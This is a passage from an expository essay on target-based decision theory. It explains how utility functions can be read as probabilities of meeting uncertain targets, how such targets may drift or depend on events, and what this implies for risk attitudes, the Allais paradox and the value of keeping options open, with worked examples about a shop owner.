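3. Construct a target with that distribution. Pick a random number ω between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and let the target T be the worst outcome whose utility is at least ω. An outcome x then meets the target exactly when U(x) ≥ ω, and the probability of this is U(x).
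4. The random number has nothing to do with the events that determine the result X of an act. Learning that X = x therefore tells us nothing about T, and

P(X meets T) = Σ P(X = x)·P(x meets T) = Σ P(X = x)·U(x) = EU(X)

The traveller who rates Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 3/4 and Cardiff at 1 has an uncertain target, which is Bangkok with probability 3/4 and Cardiff with probability 1/4. A trip to Bangkok meets the target with probability 3/4. An even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam meets it with probability 1/2, because Cardiff always meets it and Amsterdam never does. These probabilities equal the expected utilities calculated from the traveller's ratings.

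Conversely, if an agent maximizes its chance of meeting a target that is independent of its acts, the target's distribution function can serve as the agent's utility function. The agent therefore satisfies Savage's axioms, and the target-based model needs no others.

On this reading, the difference between two utilities is also a probability. U(Cardiff) − U(Bangkok) is 1/4, the chance that Cardiff would meet the target and Bangkok would not. Castagnoli and Li Calzi use this to explain why the sizes of utilities matter as well as their order. Whether an outcome meets a target depends only on how the outcome ranks against the target, but the probability of meeting it is a number on a fixed scale from 0 to 1.

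Using an uncertain target seems to solve the problem of units in adaptive utility. Suppose an agent thinks its target has distribution U₁ with probability p and U₂ otherwise. The chance that x meets the target is pU₁(x) + (1 − p)U₂(x), and the agent doesn't have to convert one unit into another. But this is the same average that Boutilier's condition gives, with both functions running from 0 to 1. It is a good guide to choice only if meeting the target matters equally in both cases. If missing one target would ruin the agent and missing the other would mildly disappoint it, the agent should not weight them by probability alone.

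### The shape of the target

The slope of the utility function at x is the density of the target at x. If all targets in a range are equally likely, the utility function is a straight line over that range and the agent is risk-neutral. If low targets are more likely than high ones, the function flattens as x grows and the agent is risk-averse.

Huynh, Nakamori and colleagues (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty with Fuzzy Targets*, illustrate this with payoffs between −10 and 10. One option pays −8, 5, −6 or 9, and the other pays −1, −4, 2 or 2, with probabilities 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in that order. Both pay 0.5 on average.

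| Density of the target from −10 to 10 | Chance that the riskier option meets it | Chance that the safer option meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Falls steadily to zero | 0.622 | 0.764 |
| Rises steadily from zero | 0.428 | 0.286 |

Castagnoli and Li Calzi joke that a risk-averse agent believes in Murphy's Law, because it thinks the worst outcomes are the most likely values of its target. This makes sense if the target is what the agent could expect to get elsewhere. If the target is what the agent needs, a low target is good news, and the agent is risk-averse because it thinks small sums will probably be enough.

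If the target has an exponential distribution with rate λ, the utility function is 1 − e^(−λx), and the coefficient of absolute risk aversion is λ at every level of money. The average target is 1/λ, so an agent twice as risk averse as another has an average target half as large.

If the target is most likely to lie near some central value and less likely to lie further away in either direction, the utility function is steepest in the middle and flatter at both ends. This S-shape is part of prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe how people choose. They found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, avoid risks among gains and take them among losses. *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty* (LiCalzi, 1999) treats the most likely target as the reference point. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the way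 an experimenter describes a choice can affect which target people use. If the question is about winning and losing, people think of their present wealth and set a target near it, but if it is about total wealth, they may think of how wealth is distributed in the population.

Prospect theory also includes loss aversion, which makes the utility function steeper for losses than for equal gains. LiCalzi shows that this requires targets a little below the reference point to be more likely than targets the same distance above it. Bordley and LiCalzi propose a lognormal target, which has a long upper tail, but this gives the opposite result. A lognormal density that peaks at 100, for example, is equally high at 50 and 200, and therefore lower at 50 than at 150. So the agent would be more sensitive to a gain of 50 than to a loss of 50. The later paper by Bordley and colleagues also includes a family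 of targets with long lower tails, and these do produce loss aversion.

### When the target depends on events

Targets are often not independent of the act. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of an investor who compares share portfolios by nominal return, although a given return buys less when inflation is high. Suppose high and low inflation are equally likely. If inflation is low, the return she needs is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 8%, and if inflation is high, anywhere from 4% to 12%.

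| | Return if inflation is high | Return if inflation is low | Chance of meeting the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio A | 10% | 4% | (0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625 |
| Portfolio B | 4% | 10% | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 |

Each portfolio offers an even chance of 4% or 10%, so every utility function for nominal returns ranks them equally. To explain a preference for A, an analyst needs a utility function that depends on inflation as well as the return. Bordley and LiCalzi think it would be easier to ask the investor for a separate target for each level of inflation, then combine the answers.

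Sometimes a change of variables restores independence. Suppose inflation is 6% when high and 2% when low. If we subtract inflation from the returns and the targets, which closely approximates their real values, the target lies between −2% and 6% in both cases. The target no longer depends on inflation, and an ordinary utility function for real returns ranks the portfolios correctly.

Other kinds of dependence don't affect choice. Suppose a job applicant hopes for a salary of £40,000 and moves her target halfway towards any offer she receives. An offer of £60,000 raises the target to £50,000, which the offer still meets. An offer of £20,000 lowers it to £30,000, which the offer still misses. Bordley and LiCalzi show that an analyst can use the original target whenever the agent moves it only part of the way towards the offer. If asked, the applicant would state a different goal after every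 offer, but her preferences among jobs would stay the same.

An agent can also have targets for several attributes at once. For example, a house may be worth buying if its price is reasonable, or if its location and facilities are both good enough. Bordley and LiCalzi calculate the chance of success the way engineers calculate a machine's reliability from the reliability of its parts. *Multiattribute preference analysis with performance targets* (Bordley and Kirkwood, 2004) develops this method and recommends it for decisions whose results depend heavily on what other people do, such as launching a new product.

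### The sure-thing principle

In *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006) consider whether we can infer from an agent's choices how its target depends on events. In their example, Julia is choosing investments for her retirement. The payoffs depend on factors such as the business cycle, but the amount she will need also depends on her health and the age of her descendants. Castagnoli and LiCalzi use only her ranking of investments whose payoffs depend on the economy, rather than asking her to rank imaginary investments that pay more if she falls ill.

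For a finite list of economic states, at least three of which matter to the agent, they need four conditions:

- **Ranking.** The agent can compare any two investments, and its comparisons are transitive.
- **Monotonicity.** A higher payment in any state that matters makes an investment better.
- **Continuity.** Small changes in the payments never cause a sudden jump in the ranking.
- **Sure-thing principle.** If two investments pay the same amounts in some of the states, the preference between them doesn't depend on what those amounts are.

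They prove that an agent meets these conditions exactly when it ranks investments by their probability of meeting a target that may depend on the state. The proof uses a result that Gerard Debreu published in 1960. He showed that such an agent maximizes a sum with a separate function for each state:

V(f) = U₁(f₁) + U₂(f₂) + … + Uₙ(fₙ)

where fᵢ is what investment f pays in state i. To get from this sum to a target, set the value of the lowest possible payment to 0 in every state. Then choose the unit so that an investment with the highest possible payment in every state has a value of 1. We can now read Uᵢ(x) as the probability that state i occurs and x meets the target. For portfolio A, this is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 under high inflation and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under low inflation, which add up to 0.625.

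The sum also shows why the sure-thing principle holds for this kind of agent. If two investments pay the same amount in some state, that state adds the same probability to both totals, so it does not affect which total is larger.

Ordinary expected utility requires a stronger condition, tradeoff consistency. If raising a payment from 0 to 4 in one state is worth as much to the agent as raising it from 4 to 8, the same must be true in every other state that matters. The investor with nominal targets violates this condition. When inflation is low, an increase from 0% to 4% improves her chances as much as one from 4% to 8%. When inflation is high, she needs at least 4%, so the first increase is useless but the second is worth a great deal. Castagnoli and LiCalzi prove that tradeoff consistency, together with the conditions on ranking, monotonicity and continuity, is equivalent to having a target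 independent of the state.

The theorem gives a unique probability for each state, but that probability may differ from what the agent believes. Suppose the investor thinks high and low inflation are equally likely, but cares twice as much about meeting her target when inflation is high. She makes the same choices as someone who cares equally in both cases and thinks the chance of high inflation is 2/3. The theorem assigns high inflation a probability of 2/3 because it assumes that the highest payment always meets the target and that meeting it matters equally in every state. Beliefs inferred from choices between menus have the same limitation, because those choices also depend on how much the agent cares about each state.

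### A target that depends on the options

A target that depends on the state still can't explain the Allais paradox, because most people's choices violate the sure-thing principle. The options can be described as bets on a ball drawn from 100. The first choice is between a sure 2,400 and a gamble that pays 2,500 on 33 balls, 2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Kahneman and Tversky found that 82% of people took the sure sum. Both options pay 2,400 on the same 66 balls, so under the principle, changing that shared payoff shouldn't change the choice. But when those balls paid nothing under either option, 83% preferred the gamble on 2,500.

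LiCalzi's explanation is that people adjust their targets to the options in front of them. Someone who could have 2,400 for certain starts to think of 2,400 as the amount to get. In his model, the target's new distribution is a weighted average of the original distribution and the distributions of the lotteries on offer. The agent then picks the lottery most likely to meet the new target.

Take the simpler version of the paradox, in which most people prefer a sure £3,000 to an 80% chance of £4,000. Suppose the original target is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £4,000. The sure sum meets it with probability 0.75 and the gamble with probability 0.8, so the agent should gamble. Now let the sure sum have weight α in the new distribution. The probability that £3,000 is enough rises to

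0.75(1 − α) + α = 0.75 + 0.25α

The gamble still succeeds with probability 0.8, because £4,000 always meets the target and £0 never does. The agent therefore takes the sure sum if α is more than 0.2. In the 100-ball version, the weight has to be about 0.27.

In the other half of the paradox, most people prefer a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. With the original target, the chances of success are 0.2 and 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which gives the usual answer. If the lottery on £3,000 has weight α here too, the lottery on £4,000 succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.6α and the lottery on £3,000 with probability 0.1875 + 0.625α, so the first is still better as long as α is less than 0.5. LiCalzi's explanation therefore covers both answers for any weight between 0.2 and 0.5. Unlike an explanation based on learning, it does not depend on which question comes first.

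Prospect theory explains these choices by supposing that people know the probabilities but don't weight outcomes in proportion to them, for instance by giving very unlikely outcomes too much weight. LiCalzi compares this to the epicycles that Ptolemy added to save the geocentric theory, but his own model also needs adjustments. For losses, he assumes that just reaching the target counts as failure. To explain why most people prefer a 0.1% chance of 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of 3,000, he has to give the first lottery more than twice the weight of the second, whereas in the earlier examples he put the weight on the safer option. Unless an analyst can measure the weights separately, the model can fit these choices but could hardly have predicted them.

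Even the direction in which the target moves is unclear. Castagnoli and Li Calzi's 1996 paper reinterprets Mark Machina's generalization of expected utility, which can also explain the paradox. In their version, the target becomes more pessimistic as the lottery gets better, while in LiCalzi's model a sure £3,000 moves the average target up from £2,000. Modesti's *Lottery-Dependent Utility via Stochastic Benchmarking* (2003) gives a similar probabilistic reading of Becker and Sarin's model, in which the utility function depends on the lottery. These models all go beyond expected utility, but deciding between them requires evidence about targets as well as choices.

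### Is the target real?

An obvious objection to the independent case is that it only renames utility. Every agent that maximizes expected utility has a target in this sense, so no choice among gambles could show that an agent lacks one. The probability isn't new either, since the traveller's utility of 3/4 for Bangkok was already the chance of Cardiff that would make her indifferent. Earlier writers called such numbers "preference probabilities" and distinguished them from real probabilities because no observable event had that probability.

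Bordley and LiCalzi reply that someone could now observe whether the outcome meets the target. This is a good answer when the target exists outside the agent's head. A government contractor usually has exact specifications to meet, and an insurer knows when it is insolvent. Bordley and colleagues describe someone saving for retirement who knows where she wants to live but not what living there will cost. An analyst could estimate the distribution of those costs from local prices, then compare it with a utility function measured from her choices among lotteries. If they differ, her utility function does not describe her uncertainty about that target. Bordley and LiCalzi's projection of future preferences is most convincing for targets like this, since we can ask what might cause rents to rise.

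Even an agent with a real target may care about more than whether it meets the target. A retiree with 95% of the money she needs is much better off than one with 10%, though both have missed the target. If a retiree cares about the size of her shortfall, the distribution of her costs is not her utility function, however well she has estimated it. The target-based reading fits an insurer better, because insolvency is closer to all or nothing.

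Many choices have no observable target. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the target might represent what the agent could get by walking away from the decision, a threshold for ruin it doesn't know exactly, or what it considers a fair result for someone in its position. They admit that none of these interpretations fully convinces them, but they find all three more illuminating than the usual explanations of utility.

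Another difficulty is that the utility function √x has no upper limit, so we cannot rescale it to run from 0 to 1 over all amounts of money. Castagnoli and Li Calzi answer that any realistic list of prizes has a maximum. If the maximum is 400, we can use √x/20. An even chance of 100 or 400 then meets the target with probability 0.75, as does a sure 225, which was also the certainty equivalent under discounting. They compare unbounded utility functions to the prior distributions with infinite totals that Bayesian statisticians use as a convenient shorthand.

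This works for predicting choices, but it makes the target look less real. If we add a prize of 900 to the list, the rescaled function becomes √x/30, and the probability that 100 meets the target falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Yet the agent's preferences are the same, and a bigger prize doesn't raise the cost of retirement. If the agent had a real target that could not exceed 400, and cared only about meeting it, it would be indifferent between 400 and 900. Its utility function would be flat above 400, and adding the larger prize would not change any of the probabilities. An analyst can therefore partly test whether a target is real by asking the agent if there is an amount beyond which more money would be no use.

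LiCalzi accepts that the two models are equivalent in the independent case, but argues that the language of targets may suggest better ways to change the theory when it fails. It can also clarify what people disagree about. Suppose three executives have different utility functions for their company's profits. If they share a target, such as the minimum profit the company needs, their utility functions differ because they estimate that target differently. Bordley and LiCalzi point out that the executives can then discuss their evidence and combine their probabilities. If each executive has a personal target, sharing evidence may not settle the disagreement. The same three utility functions could arise in either case, so an analyst would have to ask the executives what they are trying to achieve.

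## Forecasts derived from each model for the same agent

A shop owner needs her profit to cover her household's costs, but she isn't sure how much profit that takes. Measured in thousands of pounds relative to this year's profit, her target is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 100 (standard deviation 10). A supplier offers her a choice of two contracts, each affecting her profit in a single year. One adds 8 for certain, and the other adds either 20 or nothing, with equal probability. The three approaches agree on which contract she prefers if it applies this year, but disagree if it applies twelve years from now.

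### A target that follows a random walk

Bordley and LiCalzi treat the mean of the target as the agent's status quo, and suppose that it drifts at random. Each year it moves by a step Y, which has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent of earlier steps. If the mean is m₀ today, then after t years it is

M_t = m₀ + Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_t

The target in that year is T_t = M_t + e. Here e has mean zero and variance v₀, and represents the doubt about her target that the agent has at any one date, even when she knows its mean. The variances of independent quantities add up, so from today's viewpoint the target has mean m₀ and variance v₀ + tσ². If the steps and e are all normal, their sum is normal too, and

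U_t(x) = P(T_t ≤ x) = Φ((x − m₀)/√(v₀ + tσ²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1.

The coefficient of absolute risk aversion for a normal target is the distance above the mean divided by the variance. LiCalzi and Sorato (2006), in *The Pearson system of utility functions*, start from this straight line and derive the normal utility function from it. For the forecast, the coefficient is

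A_t(x) = (x − m₀)/(v₀ + tσ²)

The numerator doesn't depend on t, but the denominator grows every year. The forecast therefore shows less risk aversion above m₀ and less risk seeking below it than today's utility function does.

Suppose the variance of the shop owner's yearly step is 25. By year 12, the variance of her target is 100 + 12 × 25 = 400, and its standard deviation has doubled from 10 to 20. Her forecast coefficient goes from 0.1 today to 0.025 in year 12 at a gain of 10, and from −0.1 to −0.025 at a loss of 10.

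The earlier formula for the certainty equivalent of a normal gamble still applies, with v₀ + tσ² as the variance of the target. For a gamble with mean 10 and standard deviation 10, it gives 7.1 today and 8.9 in year 12. If the mean is −10 instead, it gives −7.1 and −8.9. As t grows, the certainty equivalent approaches the gamble's mean, so the forecast for a very distant date is close to risk-neutral.

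### Three forecasts for the shop owner

We can calculate the chance that the supplier's gamble succeeds directly, even though its payoff isn't normally distributed. This year, a sure 8 meets her target with probability Φ(0.8) = 0.788. The gamble succeeds with probability 0.5 × Φ(0) + 0.5 × Φ(2) = 0.739, so she prefers the sure 8. For year 12, we divide by 20 instead of 10. The sure 8 then succeeds with probability Φ(0.4) = 0.655 and the gamble with probability 0.5 × Φ(0) + 0.5 × Φ(1) = 0.671. Her certainty equivalent for the gamble rises from 6.4 to 8.8, so she prefers the gamble.

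| Approach | Value of the sure 8 in year 12 | Value of the gamble in year 12 | Forecast ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, with a factor of 0.9 | 0.223 | 0.209 | sure 8 |
| Learning about a fixed target | 0.788 | 0.739 | sure 8 |
| Random-walk target | 0.655 | 0.671 | gamble |

Discounting multiplies both of today's values by 0.9¹², or about 0.28, which can't change their order. With a random-walk target, the preference reverses between years 4 and 5. In year 4 the sure 8 is worth 0.714 and the gamble 0.711, and in year 5 they are worth 0.703 and 0.704.

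The same thing happens with losses. Suppose the choice is between a sure loss of 8 and an even chance of losing 20 or nothing. This year the sure loss leaves her a 0.212 chance of meeting her target and the gamble leaves her a 0.261 chance, so she gambles. For year 12 the chances are 0.345 with the sure loss and 0.329 with the gamble, so she accepts the sure loss.

The middle row of the table describes a shop owner whose needs are fixed but who is still learning what they are. Like Houlding's shopper, she can't expect learning to change her forecast on average. Her present variance is 100. If she expects a clue to reduce it to 50, the movement in her estimate accounts for the other 50. With a random-walk target, the movement of the mean adds 300 to the existing variance.

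### The forecast is an average

The random-walk forecast favours the gamble, but in year 12 the shop owner will probably choose the sure 8. By then she will know the mean M of her target, and her remaining uncertainty will have variance 100, as it does today. Her utility function will be Φ((x − M)/10), which has the same shape as today's but a different centre.

| Mean of her target in year 12 | Chance that the sure 8 meets it | Chance that the gamble meets it | Her choice then |
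|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.964 | 0.920 | sure 8 |
| 0 | 0.788 | 0.739 | sure 8 |
| 10 | 0.421 | 0.500 | gamble |
| 20 | 0.115 | 0.261 | gamble |

A higher mean lowers her risk aversion at every level of profit, so by Pratt's theorem it also raises her certainty equivalent for the gamble. She therefore switches at a single value of the mean, about 4.8. As of today, M has a standard deviation of √300, or about 17.3, so it has about a 39% chance of ending up above 4.8.

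U₁₂ is the average of these utility functions, weighted by their probabilities. It favours the gamble over the sure 8 because the gamble can raise her chance of success by as much as 0.15 if M is high, but lowers it by at most 0.06 if M is low.

An analyst who treats U₁₂ as the agent's utility function in year 12 will predict that she gambles, and this prediction has a 61% chance of being wrong. But if she has to sign one of the contracts today and cares only about meeting her target in year 12, she should choose the gamble. In year 12 she will be as cautious about profits above her new mean as she is today about profits above 0, so the flatter curve doesn't mean that she will become less cautious with age.

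The shop owner who is only learning may also choose differently later. If her clue leaves a variance of 50, she will take the gamble when her new estimate of the mean is above about 6.8. The probability of that is about 17%.

### Other ways for the mean to move

Bordley and LiCalzi present the random walk as one example and note that other processes lead to other conclusions. Here are the shop owner's chances of success in year 12 under six assumptions about the mean of her target:

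| Movement of the mean | Sure 8 | Gamble | Forecast ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.788 | 0.739 | sure 8 |
| Normal steps with variance 25 | 0.655 | 0.671 | gamble |
| Rare jumps of 50 in either direction | 0.756 | 0.712 | sure 8 |
| Normal steps and an upward drift of 1 a year | 0.421 | 0.465 | gamble |
| Normal steps and a downward drift of 1 a year | 0.841 | 0.835 | sure 8 |
| Normal steps and a pull back towards 0 | 0.731 | 0.719 | sure 8 |

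The jumps matter because Bordley and LiCalzi conclude that U_t is normal without requiring the steps to be normal. With many small steps, this is a good approximation. But suppose the shop owner's needs usually stay the same, and each year there is a 1% chance of an upheaval, such as a divorce, that moves the mean by 50 up or down. The variance of a step is 0.01 × 50² = 25, so by year 12 the variance of the target is again 400. However, there is an 89% chance that no upheaval has happened by then, so the forecast looks much like today's utility function. A forecaster therefore has to know more about the steps than their variance.

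Drift shifts the centre of U_t and also widens it. If rising prices add 1 to her needs every year, her target in year 12 has a mean of 12, and the sure 8 is more likely than not to fall short. If her needs fall by 1 a year as her children leave home, both contracts will probably be enough, and the sure 8 is slightly better. A foreseen change can also reverse the ranking without adding uncertainty. If she knows the mean will rise by 5, she can predict that she will want the gamble.

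In the last row, the mean moves a fifth of the way back to 0 each year before the next step. Its variance therefore cannot exceed 25/(1 − 0.8²), or about 69, and the variance of the target levels off at about 169. The reversal requires a variance of about 218, so it never happens. This might describe someone whose spending habits return to normal after good and bad years.

All of these forecasts assume that the payments are fixed in advance. If the contracts are instead indexed to pay 8, or 0 or 20, above whatever the mean of her target turns out to be, movements in that mean cancel out, and the chances are 0.788 and 0.739 at every date. An analyst who measures distant outcomes in real terms has already removed the uncertainty that comes from inflation, and should not include it in σ².

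Bordley and LiCalzi don't explain how to estimate σ². An analyst can get m₀ and v₀ by measuring the agent's present utility function. LiCalzi and Sorato suggest joining the measured utilities with straight lines, treating the result as a distribution, and calculating its mean, variance and two further statistics. But a single measurement doesn't show how fast the target moves, so to estimate σ² the analyst needs either a history of the target, such as records of household costs, or measurements of the same person's utility function several years apart.

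### The shape of the target also matters

When the target is normally distributed, the forecast is that greater uncertainty about it makes an agent less averse to risk over gains. Needing 5 more than expected affects the chance of success in the same way as having 5 less, so we can treat movements of the target as a random addition to the agent's wealth, which economists call a background risk. In contrast to the forecast, Gollier and Pratt (1996), in *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, consider it natural for a risk-averse person to become more cautious about other gambles when she has to bear a background risk that loses money on average.

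A formula in Keenan and Snow (2003), in *Locally Greater Vulnerability to Background Risk*, shows where the difference comes from. Let R(x) be the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, and R′ and R″ its first and second derivatives. A small background risk with mean zero increases risk aversion exactly when

R″ − 2RR′ > 0

Keenan and Snow prove this for agents who are risk-averse at every level of wealth, but the same local calculation works for a normal target above its mean. We can try three shapes:

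- **Normal target.** R is (x − m₀)/v₀, so R″ is zero and the expression equals −2(x − m₀)/v₀². This is negative above the mean, so risk aversion falls.
- **Exponential target.** R is constant and the expression is zero. Moving the target at random doesn't change the ranking of gambles, provided that every prize stays above the lowest possible target.
- **Square-root utility.** R is 1/(2x) and the expression equals 1.5/x³. This is positive, so risk aversion rises.

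For example, the agent with utility √x has a certainty equivalent of 225 for an even chance of 100 or 400. Suppose her target is equally likely to rise or fall by 60, and that it could originally be as high as 900, so neither prize is certain to meet it. Her forecast utility function is then proportional to √(x + 60) + √(x − 60), and her certainty equivalent falls to about 221.

The claim that a distant target makes people bolder over gains depends on the S-shaped curve. Someone whose present choices fit √x should become slightly more cautious as her target becomes less certain. Keenan and Snow also cite findings by Luigi Guiso and colleagues that people with riskier human capital invest more cautiously. These findings count against using a normally distributed target for wealth in general, though the people studied were uncertain about what they would have rather than what they would need.

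### A target that follows past results

The shop owner's results have no effect on her target in the random walk, but they determine it in the model in *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world* (DellaVigna and LiCalzi, 2001). The agent in this model chooses repeatedly from the same set of lotteries, each with a symmetric distribution, and always picks the one most likely to meet its current target. The mean of the target is the average of all payoffs so far, counting the agent's initial aspiration as one of them.

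Suppose the shop owner stocks one of two product lines each year, both with normally distributed profits. The steady line earns 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the risky line earns 12 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Her target equals her average past profit, which starts at 0. The line more likely to reach a target n is the one with the higher value of (μ − n)/s, where μ is its mean and s its standard deviation. At n = 0 this is 2 for the steady line and 0.6 for the risky one, so she starts with the steady line and her average climbs towards 10. When it passes 9.33, the risky line becomes more likely to reach her target. She switches, and in the long run her average settles at 12.

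If the target is below the best available mean, at least one lottery has a better than even chance of meeting it, so the agent picks a lottery whose mean is above the target, which on average pulls the target up. If the target is above the best available mean, every lottery pulls it down. If the two are equal, the best lottery has an even chance of success and every lottery with a lower mean has a smaller chance. DellaVigna and LiCalzi prove that, with a slightly stronger version of the first condition, the target converges to the best mean with probability one. The agent then always picks a lottery with the highest expected value, as a risk-neutral agent would, even though its utility function can still be S-shaped.

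The forecast for this kind of agent is nearly the opposite of the random-walk forecast. Today's mean is a poor predictor of the distant future, but an analyst who knows the available lotteries can predict where the target will end up. Uncertainty about the mean also shrinks over time. If the shop owner could stock only the steady line, the variance of her average profit after k years would be 25k/(k + 1)², which is 6.25 after one year and about 1.5 after fifteen.

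The convergence can fail if the lotteries aren't symmetric. DellaVigna and LiCalzi give two examples, both with a known target and a normal lottery that has mean 0 and standard deviation 20:

- The other lottery pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 11 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 2. It always meets a target of 1 or less, and the agent keeps choosing it until the average rises above 1. The normal lottery then becomes more likely to meet the target, and its mean of 0 pulls the average back down. The agent goes back and forth forever, in longer and longer cycles.
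- The other lottery pays −1 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 0.1. Once the target is above −1, the agent prefers the normal lottery, and the target settles at 0.

DellaVigna and LiCalzi call the final choice in the second example risk-averse, which is odd because the rejected lottery has a higher mean and a standard deviation of only 3.3. The agent takes much more risk for a slightly lower mean because doing so raises the chance of success from 10% to 50%.

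DellaVigna and LiCalzi's agent also considers only its current choice. An agent that planned ahead would notice that a good year raises the target for every later year, and might therefore avoid large successes. They predict that experienced agents will make more risk-neutral choices than beginners when payoffs are symmetric, but they knew of no experiment that had tested this.

### Are the shop owner's plans inconsistent?

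As the years pass, the shop owner will see where the mean of her target has moved and revise her forecast for year 12. Bordley and LiCalzi say this is likely to result in "temporal inconsistency". Suppose she signs for the gamble today and the mean is still 0 in year 8. Only four steps remain, so the variance of her year-12 target is now 200. The sure 8 now succeeds with probability 0.714 and the gamble with probability 0.711, so she would rather have signed for the sure 8.

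The shop owner's preference reversed because she learned that her target had not moved far in eight years, though it could have. The reversal resembles those Strotz studied, in which a plan loses its appeal merely because its date gets closer, but a change in discount weights can't be the cause here because both contracts pay out in the same year.

She can also foresee the change of mind. Her forecast today for year 12 equals the average of the forecasts she might make in year 8. If she could make a conditional plan today, she would plan to take the gamble in year 12 if the mean is above 4.8 and the sure 8 otherwise. She would still want to follow that plan in year 12, even though her preference between the two contracts changes. It would be more accurate to say that she responds to news, which a binding contract prevents her from doing.

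There is a real inconsistency if she judges outcomes in year 12 by her present target. She then plans to take the sure 8 whatever happens, because it has a 0.788 probability of success, compared with 0.739 for the alternative. But there is a 39% chance that she will abandon this plan when the time comes, which she has not allowed for.

### The value of keeping options open

Options are usually worth more over a longer horizon, because prospects become less certain and an option limits losses if they turn out badly. Bordley and LiCalzi point out that the target may become less certain too. The agent is then more willing to take risks over gains, which in their view makes an option on gains less attractive. They conclude the net effect of a longer horizon may not be obvious.

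Their argument works for some options but not for others. Suppose the shop owner holds the gamble and can buy a guarantee that raises the worst result from 0 to 8. Under today's utility function, the guarantee increases her certainty equivalent from 6.4 to 11.9, a gain of 5.5. Under the forecast for year 12, the increase is from 8.8 to 13.4, a gain of 4.6. The gain is smaller because she is forecast to mind the risk less by then. By contrast, an option to buy shares that pays 20 when the price rises and nothing otherwise has the same payoffs as the gamble, so its certainty equivalent increases from 6.4 today to 8.8 under the forecast.

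Henderson (2007), in *Valuing the option to invest in an incomplete market*, finds a similar pattern in a much fuller model. An entrepreneur can pay a fixed cost at any time to receive a single payoff, whose size changes at random until then, and she can hedge only part of the risk. The more risk-averse she is, the less the option is worth to her and the sooner she invests, because waiting exposes her to the risk she can't hedge. In some cases she invests when, under standard models, it would be best to wait forever. Henderson compares entrepreneurs with different but constant risk aversion, so applying the result to one person at two dates goes beyond what the paper shows. But if a distant target did reduce risk aversion, such an option should become more valuable.

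Uncertainty about the target also creates a reason to keep options open, independent of attitudes to risk. If the supplier lets the shop owner wait until the year of payment to pick a contract, she will know the mean of her target by then and can choose accordingly.

| Year of payment | Chance of success if she commits now | Chance of success if she can wait | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
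| 0 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.704 | 0.731 | 0.027 |
| 12 | 0.671 | 0.690 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.008 |

Waiting is most valuable at around the fifth year, when she is nearly indifferent between the contracts and so has the most to gain from learning more. Over very long horizons, the mean will probably have moved so far that both contracts succeed or both fail, and the choice between them hardly matters. Bordley and LiCalzi are therefore right that a longer horizon can increase or reduce the value of flexibility, even if the contracts become no riskier.

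*Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals* (2026) measures a similar gain for an investor with two goals. One is due at a fixed date, but she learns its cost only then. The other arrives at an unknown time. If she has promised to fund the deadline goal whenever she can afford it, she may regret the promise if the goal turns out to be expensive. If meeting that goal is worth 0.3 to her, and paying for it would reduce the value of her prospects for the other goal by 0.4, being free to skip it is worth 0.1. If the reduction were only 0.2, she would fund the goal anyway, and the freedom would add nothing.

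The gain from waiting can't be negative, since the shop owner could always ignore what she learns. Environmental economists call this gain quasi-option value. They use "option value" for the most a person would pay now for future access to something, minus the benefit she expects from it on average. The OECD explains that option value arises when people are risk-averse and can be positive or negative, whereas quasi-option value arises even if they are risk-neutral. Graham-Tomasi, in *A Time-Sequenced Approach to the Analysis of Option Value*, notes general agreement that option value can be negative when preferences are uncertain. An analyst who adds a premium for uncertain tastes therefore needs to say which of the two it represents.

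Some uncertainty about future preferences creates no reason to wait. *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation* (Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal, 1998) considers a society that is using up a fixed stock of a resource such as oil. At an unknown date, the utility of consuming it will be multiplied by a factor that may be above or below one, for example 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. If the factor is one on average, the best plan is to consume as if preferences were certain to stay the same, and the plan changes only if the average is above or below one.

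This is because multiplying utility by a constant changes how much each barrel matters but not how best to spread the remaining barrels over time. Later generations would use them the same way whatever their factor, so learning it wouldn't help them. The shop owner's case is different because a shift in her target can change which contract is better. Beltratti and colleagues also consider people who value the stock itself, as they might value a forest. Uncertainty about how much they will value it can then justify preserving either more or less of it.

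## Arguments about which utility function should guide a choice made now

American energy planners gave the environment more weight in 1973 than in 1953. A planner in 1953 could not have known how much opinion would change, but could have foreseen that it might. Witsenhausen argued from this in *On The Uncertainty of Future Preferences* (1974) that any long-range plan should allow for changing preferences. But even a planner who could predict later preferences perfectly would have to decide how much weight to give them.

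### A committee that changes its mind

Witsenhausen imagines a committee that reviews a policy at every date from 0 to T. Its opinion at date t consists of a utility function U_t and prior probabilities P_t, and both can change. He includes the probabilities for realism, and notes that changes in U_t alone would cause the same difficulties. Each utility function ranks whole histories, including the years already past, so the committee can come to regret its earlier decisions. V_t(γ) is the expected utility of a policy γ under the committee's opinion at date t. The committee then has a different ranking of policies for every date, and no agreed way to combine the rankings.

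Witsenhausen thinks the committee will most likely treat its current opinion as final. At date 0 it finds the policy that maximises V₀ and carries out the first step. At date 1 it takes that step as given, maximises V₁ over what remains, and carries out one more step. This approach, called assumed permanence, has a great practical advantage because nobody has to model how opinion will change. But the committee may make early commitments that are hard to reverse. Witsenhausen suggests that decision makers sense this risk when they reject an "optimal" plan for one that leaves more room to adjust.

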